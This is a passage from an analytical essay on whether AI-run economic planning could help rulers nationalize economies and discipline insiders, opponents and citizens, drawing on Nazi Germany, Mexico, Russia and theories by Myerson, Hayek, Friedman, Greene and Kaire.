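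Buchheim's point about cost matters for AI because a threat to take over a coal company is more believable if the government could run the mines well. An AI that could run them well might therefore make owners more obedient, even if the ruler never took over a mine.

### The expropriation of Jewish owners

Jews did not share whatever security other private owners had. From 1933, boycotts, threats and official pressure forced many to close their businesses or sell them, usually for far less than they were worth. In late 1938 the government banned Jews from running shops and workshops and gave itself the power to order the sale of any businesses they still owned.

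Flick gained from this policy. In January 1938 Göring authorized him to negotiate for the coal holdings of two branches of the Petschek family. In May, as persecution worsened, the Julius Petschek group's American negotiator halved the asking price, and Flick bought the mines.

The Ignaz Petschek group refused to negotiate. Officials hesitated for months to seize its property outright because they feared that Germans would think the state was against capitalism and that foreign and "aryan" investors would sue. They investigated the family's taxes to find a pretext, then put much of the property under a trustee.

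Flick got some of these mines too, but he had to give the Reichswerke a large share of his own hard coal in exchange. When he resisted, officials threatened to take his mines without compensation. Stallbaumer traces both episodes to the Nazi doctrine that property ultimately belonged to the nation and an owner only had the use of it, under state supervision. The regime excluded Jews from the nation, so it did not recognize any right for them to keep their property. It let Flick keep his as long as he used it for the regime's purposes.

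### Two ways to pay for an army

Temin argues that German and Soviet planning in the 1930s were more alike than their forms of ownership suggest. Both governments fixed prices, allocated materials by quota and threatened managers who disobeyed. Stalin forced peasants into collective farms. German farmers kept their land, but they could not sell it and had to deliver quotas to marketing boards at fixed prices. The two countries also came to divide national output in very similar ways, as shown in the table, where government spending includes the armed forces, health, education and administration.

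| | Consumption | Investment | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1928 | 69 percent | 20 percent | 11 percent |
| Germany, 1937 | 56 percent | 23 percent | 20 percent |
| Soviet Union, 1928 | 83 percent | 10 percent | 6 percent |
| Soviet Union, 1937 | 61 percent | 21 percent | 18 percent |

Hitler armed Germany faster than Stalin armed the Soviet Union, and with less harm to workers' living standards. Between 1935 and 1939 Germany made an average of $2.4 billion worth of munitions a year, at 1944 prices, compared with $1.6 billion in the Soviet Union and $0.5 billion in Britain. German real wages were almost the same in 1937 as in 1928, while Soviet real wages had fallen by about 40 percent on one measure.

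The comparison makes the German system look better than it was, because Germany was already an industrial country and had millions of unemployed workers and many idle factories in 1933. Germany could increase output quickly just by putting them to work. But the comparison shows that a ruler can move a large share of output to the military while most firms stay private.

By the war years, the German state was deciding much of what firms produced and enforcing its decisions by orders. This made Germany close to a command economy, although it lacked central planning and its factories still had shareholders. Temin concludes that the Nazis were socialist in practice as well as in name, which goes too far if socialism requires public ownership.

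### Why leave the firms private?

Hitler's government even sold shares in firms to private owners. During the Depression the state had bought large stakes in banks and steel, including 97 percent of Dresdner Bank. *Against the mainstream* (Bel 2010) describes how the Nazis returned many of these holdings to private owners in the mid-1930s, when no other Western capitalist country was systematically privatizing. They sold shares in three big banks, the country's largest steel company, shipping lines and the railways. Bel traces sales worth about 600 million marks between April 1934 and March 1938, or 1.4 percent of the government's revenue. He argues that the sales won support from business and helped pay for rearmament. The government gave up little control, since a 1934 law already let it supervise private banks closely.

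Private owners also had a reason to cut costs. If the army pays 200 marks for a part that costs 180 to make, an owner who gets the cost down to 170 earns 30 marks instead of 20. A salaried state manager would gain nothing unless the state rewarded him. Buchheim and Scherner say the regime kept property private partly because it believed in such incentives. Temin thinks ownership mattered most for decisions that take years to pay off. A Soviet manager typically left his post after about three years, so he had little reason to begin research that would take ten. A German manager could own shares in the firm and leave them to his children.

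Owners could also bear some of the risk. A company that built a factory for army orders might lose its investment when the orders stopped. But managers could see this, and they wanted more help when the factory was more specialized. The army paid to build many explosives plants and leased them to private companies.

The government also lacked the staff to run everything itself. A secret 1938 paper described the Four Year Plan's offices as badly understaffed and inefficient. Industry's own organizations handled much of the paperwork, and IG Farben managers filled important posts. An AI planner could do the paperwork, which would weaken this reason for keeping private owners. Labour-replacing AI could also weaken the argument about incentives by replacing the managers.

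### What planning could still add

Hitler got obedience and weapons without a central plan. A ruler who can do the same has less to gain from efficient planning than he would if he had to choose between free markets and full command, because he already has much of the control he wants. But Hitler's method suited his aims unusually well, because rearmament brought business owners large orders and they were glad to be rid of the unions. A ruler who wanted to divide the owners' wealth among the poor could expect much less cooperation.

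His government also never made its orders consistent. Suppose several offices issue permits for 24 million tonnes of steel when the mills can make only 19 million. Some firms with valid permits get no steel, so officials add a system of priorities, and soon every office calls its own orders urgent. *German Industry in the Nazi Period*, a volume Buchheim edited in 2008, finds that the regime's measures caused friction, which led to further measures that never solved all the problems. An AI planner could detect the shortfall of 5 million tonnes before anyone issued the permits. But it could not decide whether the navy or the air force should get less steel, and Göring was not neutral, because he led both the air force and the Four Year Plan.

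A ruler who leaves firms private also depends on their owners for information, and owners have a reason to exaggerate their costs when the state promises to cover them.

The regime also could not make owners want the same future it did. Hayes writes that many business leaders longed for a return to the free market and tried to keep their traditional products going. They still legally owned their firms, so they had businesses to return to. After the war, most large firms in West Germany remained in private hands. An American court sentenced Flick to seven years in prison in 1947, but he was free by 1950 and became one of the richest men in the country.

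## Why might a regime's own insiders resist a state takeover?

Friedrich Flick could not have removed Hitler, despite his coal holdings, but some rulers have allies with business interests who could remove them. A president may owe his position to a general who owns a cement works, a governor with shares in a bank, and a party boss whose brother imports most of the country's cars. These people belong to his ruling coalition, the insiders whose support he needs to stay in power. Taking over every firm in the country would include taking over theirs, which gives them a reason to resist.

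A ruler considering nationalizing everything has more to fear from insiders, such as his officers, than from other owners, such as shopkeepers, because insiders are better able to remove him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed about a tenth.

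### Why a ruler needs people who can remove him

A leader who wants to take power has to promise his supporters rewards that he can deliver only after he wins. Once he has won, he no longer needs most of them from day to day, and no judge can make him keep his promises. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) asks when supporters would believe such promises.

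His example is a ruler who collects 90 a year and faces a challenger every five years on average. The ruler and each challenger have 30 captains, so each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting costs a captain 5, and everyone discounts future income at 5 percent a year. A captain will fight only if the ruler pays him at least

5 × (0.05 + 0.2) / 0.5 = 2.5 a year,

where 0.2 is the yearly rate of challenges and 0.5 is the chance of winning. The 30 captains then cost 75 a year and the ruler keeps 15.

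If the ruler keeps his promises, his future income is worth 100 to him today. If he stops paying everyone, he can spend the whole 90 a year until the next challenger defeats him, which is worth 360. If the captains who support him could only desert him at the next battle, they would foresee this and refuse to fight for him. But if they can depose him as soon as he cheats one of them, he gains nothing by cheating, so he pays. The ruler is therefore better off giving his supporters a court or council where they can compare grievances and, if necessary, overthrow him.

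A ruler's court protects only the people its members care about. Myerson notes that a ruler can keep his courtiers' trust while cheating someone they consider alien. In Nazi Germany, the Petschek families lost their mines while Flick kept his, which fits this part of the theory well.

Stalin does not fit the theory, because he killed many of the people who had helped him rise. Myerson treats him as an exception, a tyrant who made his supporters too suspicious of one another to act together. Myerson adds that Stalin's early supporters must have misjudged him, and that the Soviet elite secured its privileges after his death. Still, Stalin created the most complete command economy of his time, so the theory explains what insiders want from a ruler better than it explains whether they get it.

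### Mexico's protected owners

Property can strengthen insiders' position by giving them money that does not come from the ruler's treasury. Meng makes a related argument in *Accessing the State*, that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other elites access to the state and so make those elites potential challengers.

When Porfirio Díaz took power in Mexico in 1876, the presidency had changed hands dozens of times since independence, and investors had little reason to trust any government. *The Politics of Property Rights* (2003), by Stephen Haber, Armando Razo and Noel Maurer, describes how Díaz made his promises believable by protecting the property of selected bankers and manufacturers instead of trying to protect everyone's. He limited their competition, and they shared the profits with powerful politicians, some of whom sat on their boards.

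Suppose this protection gave a bank a rent of 20 million pesos a year. If the bank passed 8 million of it to ministers and state governors, its owners would still be much better off. Díaz could then not seize the bank without cutting the income of men who might raise a rebellion. Borrowers paid for the arrangement through more expensive loans.

Mexican industry grew under this system, and Díaz ruled for most of the next 35 years. But the bargain restrained him only towards the people who were part of it. Villagers had no such partners, and many lost their land to large estates before the revolution that overthrew him in 1911.

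Sometimes the ruler himself is one of the owners. Polishchuk and Syunyaev (2014) point out that an autocrat who owns businesses benefits from secure property rights like any other owner. This extends McGuire and Olson's argument that a ruling group with large market earnings will tax lightly. But a ruler may be able to protect his own businesses without protecting other people's property.

### What the general would lose

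Suppose a general owns a cement works that earns him $5 million a year, and he expects it to keep earning that for thirty years, first for him and then for his daughter. Ignoring interest, the works is worth $150 million. If the state took it over, the ruler might appoint him to run it. But if he had a one in five chance of being dismissed each year, he would keep the post for five years on average, so it would have to pay $30 million a year to be worth as much. As the owner, he could also hide some of his profits from the ruler or move them to a bank in Zurich, which is harder to do with pay from a state job.

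The ruler could promise the general the post for life, but the general would have to trust him to keep his word. Better planning does not solve this problem, because even if an AI ran the cement works as well as the general had, the general would have exchanged an asset for a promise. The ruler could pay him in advance, perhaps into a foreign account, but a general with $150 million abroad would depend less on the ruler.

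A ruler may want insiders to depend on him. Baturo and Olar argue that autocrats keep insiders loyal through how they appoint, dismiss and reshuffle them over the years. In Belarus, the 2020 protests were larger than any before, yet hardly any of President Lukashenko's officials defected apart from a former culture minister. The state owns much of Belarusian industry, so Lukashenko could take away the livelihoods of many senior people by dismissing them. That may have discouraged defections, though fear and the loyalty of his police could also explain why so few left.

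Insiders can stop a takeover only if they act together. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, measures their ability to do this in 204 autocracies between 1946 and 2017. The measure combines how much power the ruler shares with them and how united they are:

capacity to act together = power shared + (unity × power shared).

If shared power and unity are each measured from 0 to 1, insiders with shared power of 0.8 score 1.6 when fully united and 0.8 when completely divided. Insiders with shared power of only 0.1, roughly the position of North Korea's party elite, score at most 0.2, even when fully united.

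Weaker factions often side with the ruler because they expect stronger ones to cheat them after a coup. Kaire therefore thinks a dictator is safer sharing power with many groups than with a few. A ruler taking over the economy could use the same divisions, for example by seizing a governor's bank one year with a general's approval, then seizing the general's cement works the next year.

### When insiders want a bigger state

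Insiders have little reason to object when the state takes over outsiders' firms. *The Dynamics of Property Rights in Modern Autocracies* (Cao and Lagunoff, 2020) models an autocrat who represents an elite group and can take both public assets and outsiders' private property. Taking outsiders' property gives insiders something to share. After Nasser's nationalizations in Egypt, army officers got many of the jobs running the nationalized firms, while the families that had owned these firms had no place in his government.

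Soviet officials lived for decades with an economy in which they owned almost nothing. Their cars, country houses and access to special shops all came with their posts. Leon Trotsky predicted in 1936 that officials would eventually want property, because they could not pass their posts on to their children.

Many Soviet officials took state property when they had the chance. Steven Solnick, in *Stealing the State* (1998), compares what happened under Gorbachev to a run on a bank. Officials had day-to-day control of buildings, money and equipment, but they had expected the centre to punish anyone who stole them. When they began to doubt this, each had a reason to act quickly, because colleagues might take everything first. In the Komsomol, the party's youth league, officials used the organization's money and privileges to start businesses. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a Komsomol official in Moscow,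 started one that became a bank and later bought the oil company Yukos.

Solnick's account shows that insiders may prefer owning property even when their posts are secure. It is weaker evidence that they would have fought to keep property they already had, because they seized the property when hardly anyone was trying to stop them.

### Russia's oligarchs and their president

By 2003, 22 business groups controlled about 40 percent of the Russian economy. Guriev and Sonin (2007), in *Dictators and Oligarchs*, use a model to explain why most of the groups' owners, known as oligarchs, supported Vladimir Putin and then could not control him.

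Suppose two oligarchs can each either run their own business or try to grab the other's by bribing judges and officials. Each earns 6 if both run their businesses and 4 if both grab. If only one grabs, he gets 9 and the other gets 1. Each earns more by grabbing, whether or not the other does, so both grab and end up with 4. They would gain from a ruler who could stop them.

A weak ruler, whom either of the two oligarchs can remove alone, cannot stop them from grabbing, because an oligarch who wants to grab can remove him first. A strong ruler, whom they can remove only together, can stop the grabbing, but he needs only one oligarch's support, so he can rob the other. If the victim tries to organize a removal, the ruler bribes the other oligarch to refuse. With more oligarchs, he can rob one fewer than the number needed to remove him, so if removal takes five, he can rob four.

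The oligarchs may therefore choose a weak ruler even though a strong one would make the economy more productive. Choosing a strong one is also hard to undo, so they are more likely to wait when the future is uncertain. The model leaves out agreements that could protect them, such as Díaz's arrangement with his governors.

Putin campaigned on law and order, and most of the oligarchs backed him. Of the seven bankers who were said to control half the economy in 1996, two later went into exile and one, Khodorkovsky, went to prison. The state's takeover of his oil company, Yukos, ruined him but benefited another insider, Igor Sechin, one of Putin's closest aides. Sechin chaired the state oil company Rosneft, which became much larger when it got the main part of Yukos.

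Since 2022, Russia's remaining business owners have learned how little protection they have from the state. The banker Oleg Tinkov condemned the invasion of Ukraine in spring 2022, then sold his stake in his bank for what he said was 3 percent of its value. Russian courts have since handed many other private companies to the state, including Moscow's Domodedovo airport in 2025, and the state has resold some of them. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the insider who did rebel openly, had a private army, and no leading businessman joined him. Wealthy owners have been able to do little to restrain Putin because they have been unable to act together and have had no soldiers of their own.

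Most of the Russian economy outside sectors such as oil, banking and arms remains in private hands. Putin can take a firm from a disloyal owner and give it to a loyal one. If he took every firm, he would have fewer rewards to offer.

### Insiders also fear free markets

A ruler who opens the economy can upset his coalition too. A general's cement works may lose customers to a foreign competitor, and a new class of rich businessmen may want a say in government. José Kaire, a political scientist at Arizona State University, studies how rulers respond. In *The road to repression* (2025), he asks why dictatorships that embraced free markets did not become gentler, even though many supporters of free markets had expected them to.

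He argues that rulers compensate their insiders by cracking down on outsiders. If insiders are strong enough to stage a coup, a ruler who lets in foreign competition has to show that he will still protect them from political rivals. To reassure the ruling party's elite, for example, Mexico's presidents repressed an opposition they had long tolerated. If insiders are weak, the ruler can open the economy without offering them anything.

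In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, an interview about the book, Kaire (2026) says that about half of all autocracies, including Malaysia and Senegal, became more abusive after opening their economies. He also says he estimated that most dictatorships that opened their economies followed this pattern. These figures do not show how much of the abuse the reforms caused. An earlier article, *Compensating Autocratic Elites* (Kaire, 2019), provides better evidence. It compares autocracies around the world and finds that economic opening goes with more repression where insiders can threaten the ruler.

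Opening an economy also causes protests, so repression may rise because rulers are suppressing them. Nelson and Dinkel (2024), in *IMF Lending Programs and Repression in Autocracies*, argue that repression worsens when autocracies borrow from the International Monetary Fund, partly because the reforms it demands cause unrest. Both explanations may be right, but repression should rise most where protests are largest if rulers are reacting to them, and where a coup is most likely, even without protests, if rulers are compensating insiders. The 2019 findings favour compensation, though strong insiders may also be better at organizing repression.

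Cuba may soon provide another test. Kaire argues that because the party and the army gained power under Raúl Castro, the market reforms Cuba has begun under American pressure could bring more repression.

His theory suggests that insiders defend whatever arrangement already pays them. Generals who own factories would resist nationalization, while those who live off state companies would resist competition unless they could get the companies for themselves. The theory also suggests that a ruler might overcome insiders' resistance to a takeover by giving them more power over everyone else, in which case citizens would gain nothing from the insiders' bargaining power.

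### If the ruler needs fewer people

Miguel de la Madrid, Mexico's president in the 1980s, recalled that his power grew when new political groups entered the regime, because the old guard "understood that they were not indispensable". AI could have a similar effect. Kaire expects it to create new business leaders who owe their success to the ruler. AI could also do much of the insiders' work.

AI's effect on this resistance depends on which insiders it replaces. An AI planner would replace managers and clerks, who rarely overthrow rulers. It would make a takeover easier to run, but generals would still command the army. If machines could fight for the ruler, he would not need soldiers to believe his promises, so he would not need a court that could remove him.

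Suppose machines could replace all 30 of Myerson's captains for a total of 40 a year. If the ruler then took over the economy and his revenue fell by 30 percent, from 90 to 63, he would keep 23, compared with 15 when he had captains to pay. He would keep 50 if he left the firms private, so the machines would not give him a financial reason to take over. But a ruler who wanted control could now afford it, even though planning was as wasteful as before. He would also be safer. In the earlier comparison of income and survival, raising a ruler's chance of surviving a takeover from 0.5 to 0.8 is enough to make the takeover worthwhile despite a 30 percent penalty.

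AI could weaken insiders before it replaced any soldiers. Kaire notes that members of an elite usually learn what their colleagues really think by meeting informally, out of the dictator's hearing. Software that monitored their phones and tracked who met whom could make those conversations too dangerous. Stalin used informers and purges to prevent such conversations, which badly damaged his army and administration.

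Insiders could foresee that autonomous weapons would let the ruler replace them. In Myerson's model, courtiers have to control whom the ruler recruits, because a ruler who can replace his supporters freely has no reason to pay them. Generals would have the same reason to control the purchase of autonomous weapons, perhaps by insisting that each machine be put under a local commander. They might even remove the ruler while they still could. A careful ruler would start with a few drones for the presidential guard and rely on each general to wait for another to risk objecting.

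Someone would also have to maintain the machines. If any one of three engineers could shut them all down, the ruler would have to keep all three content. He would probably change the system so that a shutdown required all three engineers' passwords, and then he would have to keep only one engineer content.

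## Does private wealth protect political opposition?

Insiders can bargain with a ruler because he needs them. He doesn't need ordinary opponents, so they have to organize, which takes money and time. A party pays for offices, leaflets and staff, and its members need incomes that the government can't cut off. Hayek and his fellow economist Milton Friedman argued that opponents can get these things only where much of the economy is in private hands. If they were right, a state takeover would weaken the opposition even if AI planning worked as well as markets do.

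### The argument from Hayek and Friedman

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek replied to planners who promised to be dictators only in economic matters. He argued that economic matters can't be separated from the rest of life, because people need goods and services for everything else they care about. A congregation needs a building, for example, and a newspaper needs paper. Whoever runs the whole economy therefore controls "the means for all our ends" and has to decide which ends to serve.

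In a market economy, people who lose money choose what to give up. A woman whose pay falls by $50 might skip a restaurant meal and keep buying an opposition newspaper. A planner who decides what the shops stock can make her give up the newspaper instead. Hayek thought that letting her spend her wages freely would reduce the planner's power over her only slightly, since he would still control what there was to buy. Even limited controls can have wide effects. In Hayek's example, a government that rations foreign currency can decide who travels abroad and who reads foreign books.

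Hayek thought the freedom to change jobs probably mattered even more. Few people have many jobs to choose from, but most can leave an intolerable one if they accept some sacrifice. If there is only one employer, they have nowhere else to work. He quoted Leon Trotsky's remark that where the state is the only employer, opposition means "death by slow starvation". Hayek didn't object to the state guaranteeing everyone enough food, shelter and clothing to stay healthy. He also didn't think elections would solve the problem, because a majority can use unlimited power arbitrarily too.

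This argument holds even if planning is not wasteful. Hayek noted that many socialist economists no longer claimed that planning would produce more than markets, and hoped only that it would produce as much. FEE, an American free-market foundation, quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought a planned economy harmed democracy more by giving leaders the resources to stay in power than by being inefficient.

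Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) argued that a group campaigning for capitalism in a socialist country would have to get its wages, printing paper and meeting halls from the state it opposed. In Friedman's view, a group campaigning for socialism in a capitalist country needs only a few rich sympathizers, as Karl Marx had in Friedrich Engels, and can buy paper from a mill that will sell to anyone who pays. In an earlier version of the essay, included in Liberty Fund's *Friedman on Capitalism and Freedom*, he calls competitive capitalism necessary but not sufficient for political freedom.

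One of Friedman's examples was the Hollywood blacklist. From 1947 the big studios refused to hire writers they suspected of communism, but some producers secretly bought scripts from them. Dalton Trumbo, a blacklisted writer, sold a story under a false name, and it won an Oscar in 1957. Friedman took this as evidence that somebody will hire a good writer whatever his politics. But the studios were private companies, acting under pressure from Congress, and many of the people they blacklisted never worked in film again.

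### An income the state cannot cut off

*Economic Autonomy and Democracy*, McMann's book about Russia and Kyrgyzstan after communism, describes a school director who founded a local branch of a political party. Between 1991 and 1997, provincial officials dismissed him three times for his politics. Other members had similar trouble at work, and the branch shrank from 100 people to 12. The director could not find a job outside the officials' control, so he and his colleagues closed the branch, although the party was thriving in other regions.

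He lacked what McMann calls economic autonomy, the ability to earn a living independent of the state. People might join a single march because their friends are going, but before committing to years of party work, they consider whether they could lose their jobs. According to Dissent's review, *Economic Autonomy and Democracy*, she compared two provinces in each country and found that people's willingness to take part in civic life depended on their economic autonomy. Four provinces are too few to rule out other causes. For example, a governor who harasses opponents may also keep private business small, and people may stay out of civic life because of the harassment.

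Economic growth can produce a large, educated middle class and still leave few people who feel free to oppose the government. Many political scientists expected a growing middle class to demand democracy, but *The Autocratic Middle Class* (Rosenfeld 2021) reports that in many autocracies the state employs much of that class, including teachers, doctors and engineers. Using surveys from former communist countries, Rosenfeld finds that middle-class people who work for the state support democracy less than those who work for private firms. In related research on the Moscow protests of 2011 and 2012, she found that professionals in state jobs were less likely to take part than those in private jobs. The jobs may not explain the whole difference, because people who like the government may be more willing to work for it.

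### Money for campaigns

In many African countries, an opposition candidate for president needs votes from several ethnic groups. In *Financing Africa's democratic opposition*, a summary of his 2012 book, Arriola (2014) writes that candidates usually have to pay politicians from other groups for endorsements. Those politicians want the money before the election because a winner may not keep his promises. A sitting president can take the money from the treasury, but his challengers have to ask business owners.

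Some business owners would like to donate to the opposition but are afraid to. A coffee trader who needs a loan before each harvest could lose her business by donating if the government controls the banks. Arriola found that in African elections between 1990 and 2005, opposition parties were more likely to form alliances across ethnic lines where there were more commercial banks or where private firms had more access to credit. These measures predicted alliances more consistently than electoral rules or ethnic divisions did.

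Kenya's government was short of money in the 1990s and had to loosen its control of banks, while Cameroon's government had oil and refused to do so. An opposition alliance won Kenya's presidency in 2002. Cameroon's opposition remained divided, and Paul Biya, who became president in 1982, won an eighth term in 2025. A government that is too poor to resist bank reform may also be too poor to buy votes, so the reform may not fully explain the Kenyan opposition's victory. Arriola's history of the banks makes it less likely that the government's lack of money is the whole explanation. Presidents at independence let banks spread if their own ethnic group grew export crops, because the loans would enrich their supporters. Other presidents feared that banks would enrich their rivals.

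The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) held Mexico's presidency for 71 years, and Greene (2007), in *Creating Competition*, attributes much of this to its use of state companies. The party diverted money from their budgets, gave jobs at the companies to its supporters, and chose the officials who might have objected. Its funds shrank as the government privatized most of these companies. State firms' share of national output fell from 22.3 percent in 1983 to 5.5 percent in 2000, and the PRI lost the presidency in 2000. Greene told UT Austin News that such parties lose when "they run out of chicken", meaning food and other gifts for voters (*With close look at Mexico, government professor explains why powerful parties lose*, 2007).

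Greene also explains why a rich ruling party faces weak opponents. In a simplified version of his model, an ambitious politician compares parties by

chance of winning × (value of office + value of speaking for the party's views) − cost of joining.

A moderate might value holding office at 10, speaking for the ruling party at 4 and speaking for the opposition at 8. If the ruling party wins 90 percent of the time and joining it carries no penalty, her expected payoff from joining is 0.9 × 14 = 12.6. If the opposition wins 10 percent of the time and joining it carries a penalty of 1, her expected payoff is 0.1 × 18 − 1 = 0.8. She joins the ruling party, and only people who detest its policies join the opposition, which then puts forward candidates too extreme for most voters. If each party had an even chance of winning, her expected payoff would be 7 from the ruling party and 8 from the opposition,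 so she would join the opposition.

In 1999 Greene's team surveyed 1,470 leaders and activists from Mexico's three main parties. Opposition members who had joined in the 1970s, when state firms were large, held more extreme economic views than those who joined in the late 1990s. Among people who wanted to run for office, the size of the state sector in the year they joined helped predict their economic views, even after Greene controlled for repression, age and education. But his models explain only about a tenth of the differences in views, and he had to infer how recruits thought in the 1970s from what they said in 1999.

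Private donors only partly explain the PRI's defeat. The party's share of campaign spending fell from 72 percent in 1994 to 38 percent in 2000, partly because the government had begun to fund all parties under published rules. An account from the Hoover Institution also emphasizes foreign trade, because some towns came to think they could do better by selling to the United States than by staying loyal to the PRI. Still, Greene (2010), in *The Political Economy of Authoritarian Single-Party Dominance*, finds the same link between privatization and defeat when comparing ruling parties across countries. Malaysia is a partial exception. Greene attributes its ruling party's survival partly to its control of large companies, which it kept after the Asian financial crisis of 1997. But the party lost the 2018 election while the state still owned much of big business.

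Private money can also support an uprising. *The Color of Money* (Radnitz 2010) compares the countries that emerged from the Soviet Union. Those that privatized gained business owners whose interests sometimes clashed with the ruler's, and some of these owners paid for protests after rigged elections. In Ukraine in 2004, for instance, the confectionery magnate Petro Poroshenko backed the protesters, and his television channel covered them when larger channels would not. Opposition was smaller and weaker in the countries that did not privatize.

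### Owners who support the ruler

Many business owners do not want to fund an opposition. Bellin (2000) argues in *Contingent Democrats* that owners support democracy only when it serves their interests. They tend to back an authoritarian government if they depend on it for loans, contracts or protection from imports, or if they fear what poor voters would do with power. In Tunisia, the subject of her later book, industrialists had built their businesses with tariff protection and cheap credit from the state, and they rarely challenged it. Bellin finds that trade unions can behave similarly when the state gives their members better conditions than other workers.

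Rich owners may even use their influence to limit competition. *Political Capitalism* (2015) follows 100 countries from 1971 to 2010 and finds that higher income inequality reduced economic freedom, while economic freedom had no effect on inequality. It attributes this to a wealthy elite using its political power to protect its businesses. Díaz's favoured bankers in Mexico protected theirs in much the same way a century earlier.

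Markets can therefore grow for decades under a dictatorship, sometimes alongside more repression, as Kaire found. China has hundreds of billionaires but no legal opposition party. Econlib's *Capitalism and freedom* (2024) acknowledges that China is the worst case for Friedman, but notes that its people gained some freedoms while losing others, and can now choose where to live and what work to do. These freedoms are valuable, but they don't let people vote out the Communist Party. China doesn't disprove Friedman's claim, because he said only that political freedom requires capitalism. That claim gives little support to anyone who expects private business to bring political freedom by itself.

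### Has any country been free without private property?

*You have nothing to lose but your chains?* (Benzecry, Reinarts and Smith, 2024) tested Hayek's version of the claim with expert ratings of state ownership and political liberties around the world. It found no country that combined a state-owned economy with political freedom for long. Belarus and Ukraine did so briefly while leaving communism. *Examining the Hayek-Friedman hypothesis on economic and political freedom* (Lawson and Clark, 2010) used a broader measure of economic freedom and data on up to 123 countries since 1970. It found few countries that had political freedom without economic freedom.

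These results make it hard to tell which came first. Nearly every government that took over a whole economy had already banned its rivals, so the data contain almost no cases of a democracy nationalizing everything and then losing its opposition. In *Capitalism And Freedom?*, Pryor (2010) finds a strong correlation between capitalism and political freedom around the year 2000, but argues that changes during the nineteenth century refute Friedman. He thinks capitalism and political freedom are both related to education and other shared causes. In *Political and Economic Freedom, and the Social Orders*, Kapás and Czeglédi defend the weaker claim that economic freedom is necessary for free countries to remain free.

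Partial state ownership seems compatible with a strong opposition. Britain's Labour government nationalized about a fifth of the economy after 1945, and voters removed it in 1951. Opposition can also begin without much private wealth. The Polish trade union Solidarity recruited millions of workers from state factories in 1980 and 1981, until the government suppressed it. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that opposition cannot last in a wholly state-owned economy than the claim that each nationalized industry makes a country less free.

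### What Khodorkovsky's money could not buy

By 2003 Khodorkovsky, the former Komsomol official who owned much of Yukos, was the richest man in Russia. He gave money to the country's two main liberal parties and to some Communist candidates, and at a televised meeting that February he complained to President Putin about official corruption. In October armed officers boarded his plane at a Siberian airport and arrested him for fraud and tax evasion, and he spent ten years in prison.

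The authorities then billed Yukos for more than $20 billion in back taxes. In December 2004 they auctioned its largest production unit. An unknown company won with a bid of about $9.4 billion, and state-owned Rosneft bought that company within days. Politics may not have been the only motive. Khodorkovsky had been discussing the sale of a large stake to an American oil company, and some of Putin's associates wanted Yukos for themselves. But after Khodorkovsky's arrest, few wealthy Russians funded a party that the Kremlin disliked.

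Khodorkovsky's fortune gave him little protection because Putin could take it with little harm to himself. The wells could pump oil without Khodorkovsky, and the price of oil was rising. Many Russians also thought he had no right to the company, which he had acquired in a rigged privatization. Taking a business can do a ruler more harm. After Mexico's government nationalized the banks in 1982, Greene reports, angry business owners joined the opposition National Action Party, which won the presidency in 2000.

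AI could make many other businesses as easy to seize as an oilfield. A restaurant chain might earn 100 a year and pay 30 in taxes. If its managers and suppliers would leave after a seizure, cutting its earnings to 40, the state would gain only 10 by taking all the earnings, which may not be worth frightening every other investor. If AI could keep the earnings at 95, the state would gain 65. An owner can take more political risks when his business would run worse without him.

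### Amount, number of owners, or security?

Private wealth seems to help the opposition mainly when the ruler cannot take or threaten it. Khodorkovsky had far more money than the business owners who funded Kenya's opposition, but they could borrow from banks the government did not control. A large fortune can even endanger its owner, because it makes him a more rewarding target.

Spreading wealth among many owners helps protect political opponents only if the government has no easy way to threaten all the owners. Suppose a dismissed activist applies to twenty firms, each with a 10 percent chance of daring to hire her. If the firms decide independently, she has an 88 percent chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.9²⁰), compared with 10 percent if there is only one employer. But if all twenty depend on loans from the same state bank, they may all refuse for fear of losing that credit, and she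 is then hardly better off than with one employer.

Secure income need not come from private property. Hayek himself thought that judges, whom the state pays, should have complete job security so that they could be independent. Mexico's opposition also benefited from public money paid under fixed rules. But a ruler who controls the courts can ignore such rules. Private money, especially money held abroad, may then be the only kind he cannot stop.

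Bidzina Ivanishvili, Georgia's richest man, made a fortune in Russia that was worth more than a third of Georgia's yearly output. When he founded an opposition alliance in 2011, the government took away his citizenship and fined him tens of millions of dollars, but it could not take enough to stop him, and his alliance won the 2012 election. He has dominated Georgian politics ever since, and his party's government has jailed several opposition leaders. His large, secure fortune helped the opposition win, but because one man owned it, the next opposition had to compete with a government backed by the country's richest man.

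## How does control of jobs, housing and food discipline citizens?

Most people who oppose a government are not rich, but they have a job, a home and a way to get food. Livelihood dependence means that the state can take away a person's job, home or food. If the state took over the whole economy, nearly everyone would be dependent in this way, however well an AI ran the factories.

### Why the threat works

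Taking away someone's livelihood is cheaper and quieter than imprisoning them. Jailing a teacher for two years requires police, a court and a cell, and may make her famous. A headmaster can dismiss her with a letter citing the budget. The state then saves her salary, and her colleagues can still guess the real reason.

How much a dismissed teacher loses depends on where else she can work. Suppose she earned $400 a month. If a private school hires her after two months at $350 a month, she loses $1,300 in the first year. If the state runs every school and none will hire her, she loses $4,800 in that year, and perhaps also the flat that came with the job.

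Control of jobs, housing and food may help explain why communist parties stayed in power for decades while their economies stagnated and few people still believed the official ideology. The sociologist Andrew Walder (1994), in *The decline of communist power*, argues that party officials could control people who depended on them and could not get what they needed elsewhere. To do so, officials also had to know what people said and did, and have something worth giving or taking away.

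A new flat is a valuable reward when families are sharing kitchens, but Walder points out that it loses its value once nearly everyone has a decent one. If AI planning ended shortages, officials could no longer use flats as favours, just as Molotov could no longer have used trucks. They could still punish people, because the only landlord in a city can refuse someone a home even when there are plenty of good flats. Punishment can also interfere with officials' own work, so a factory director who needs a skilled welder to meet his target may ignore what the welder says about the party.

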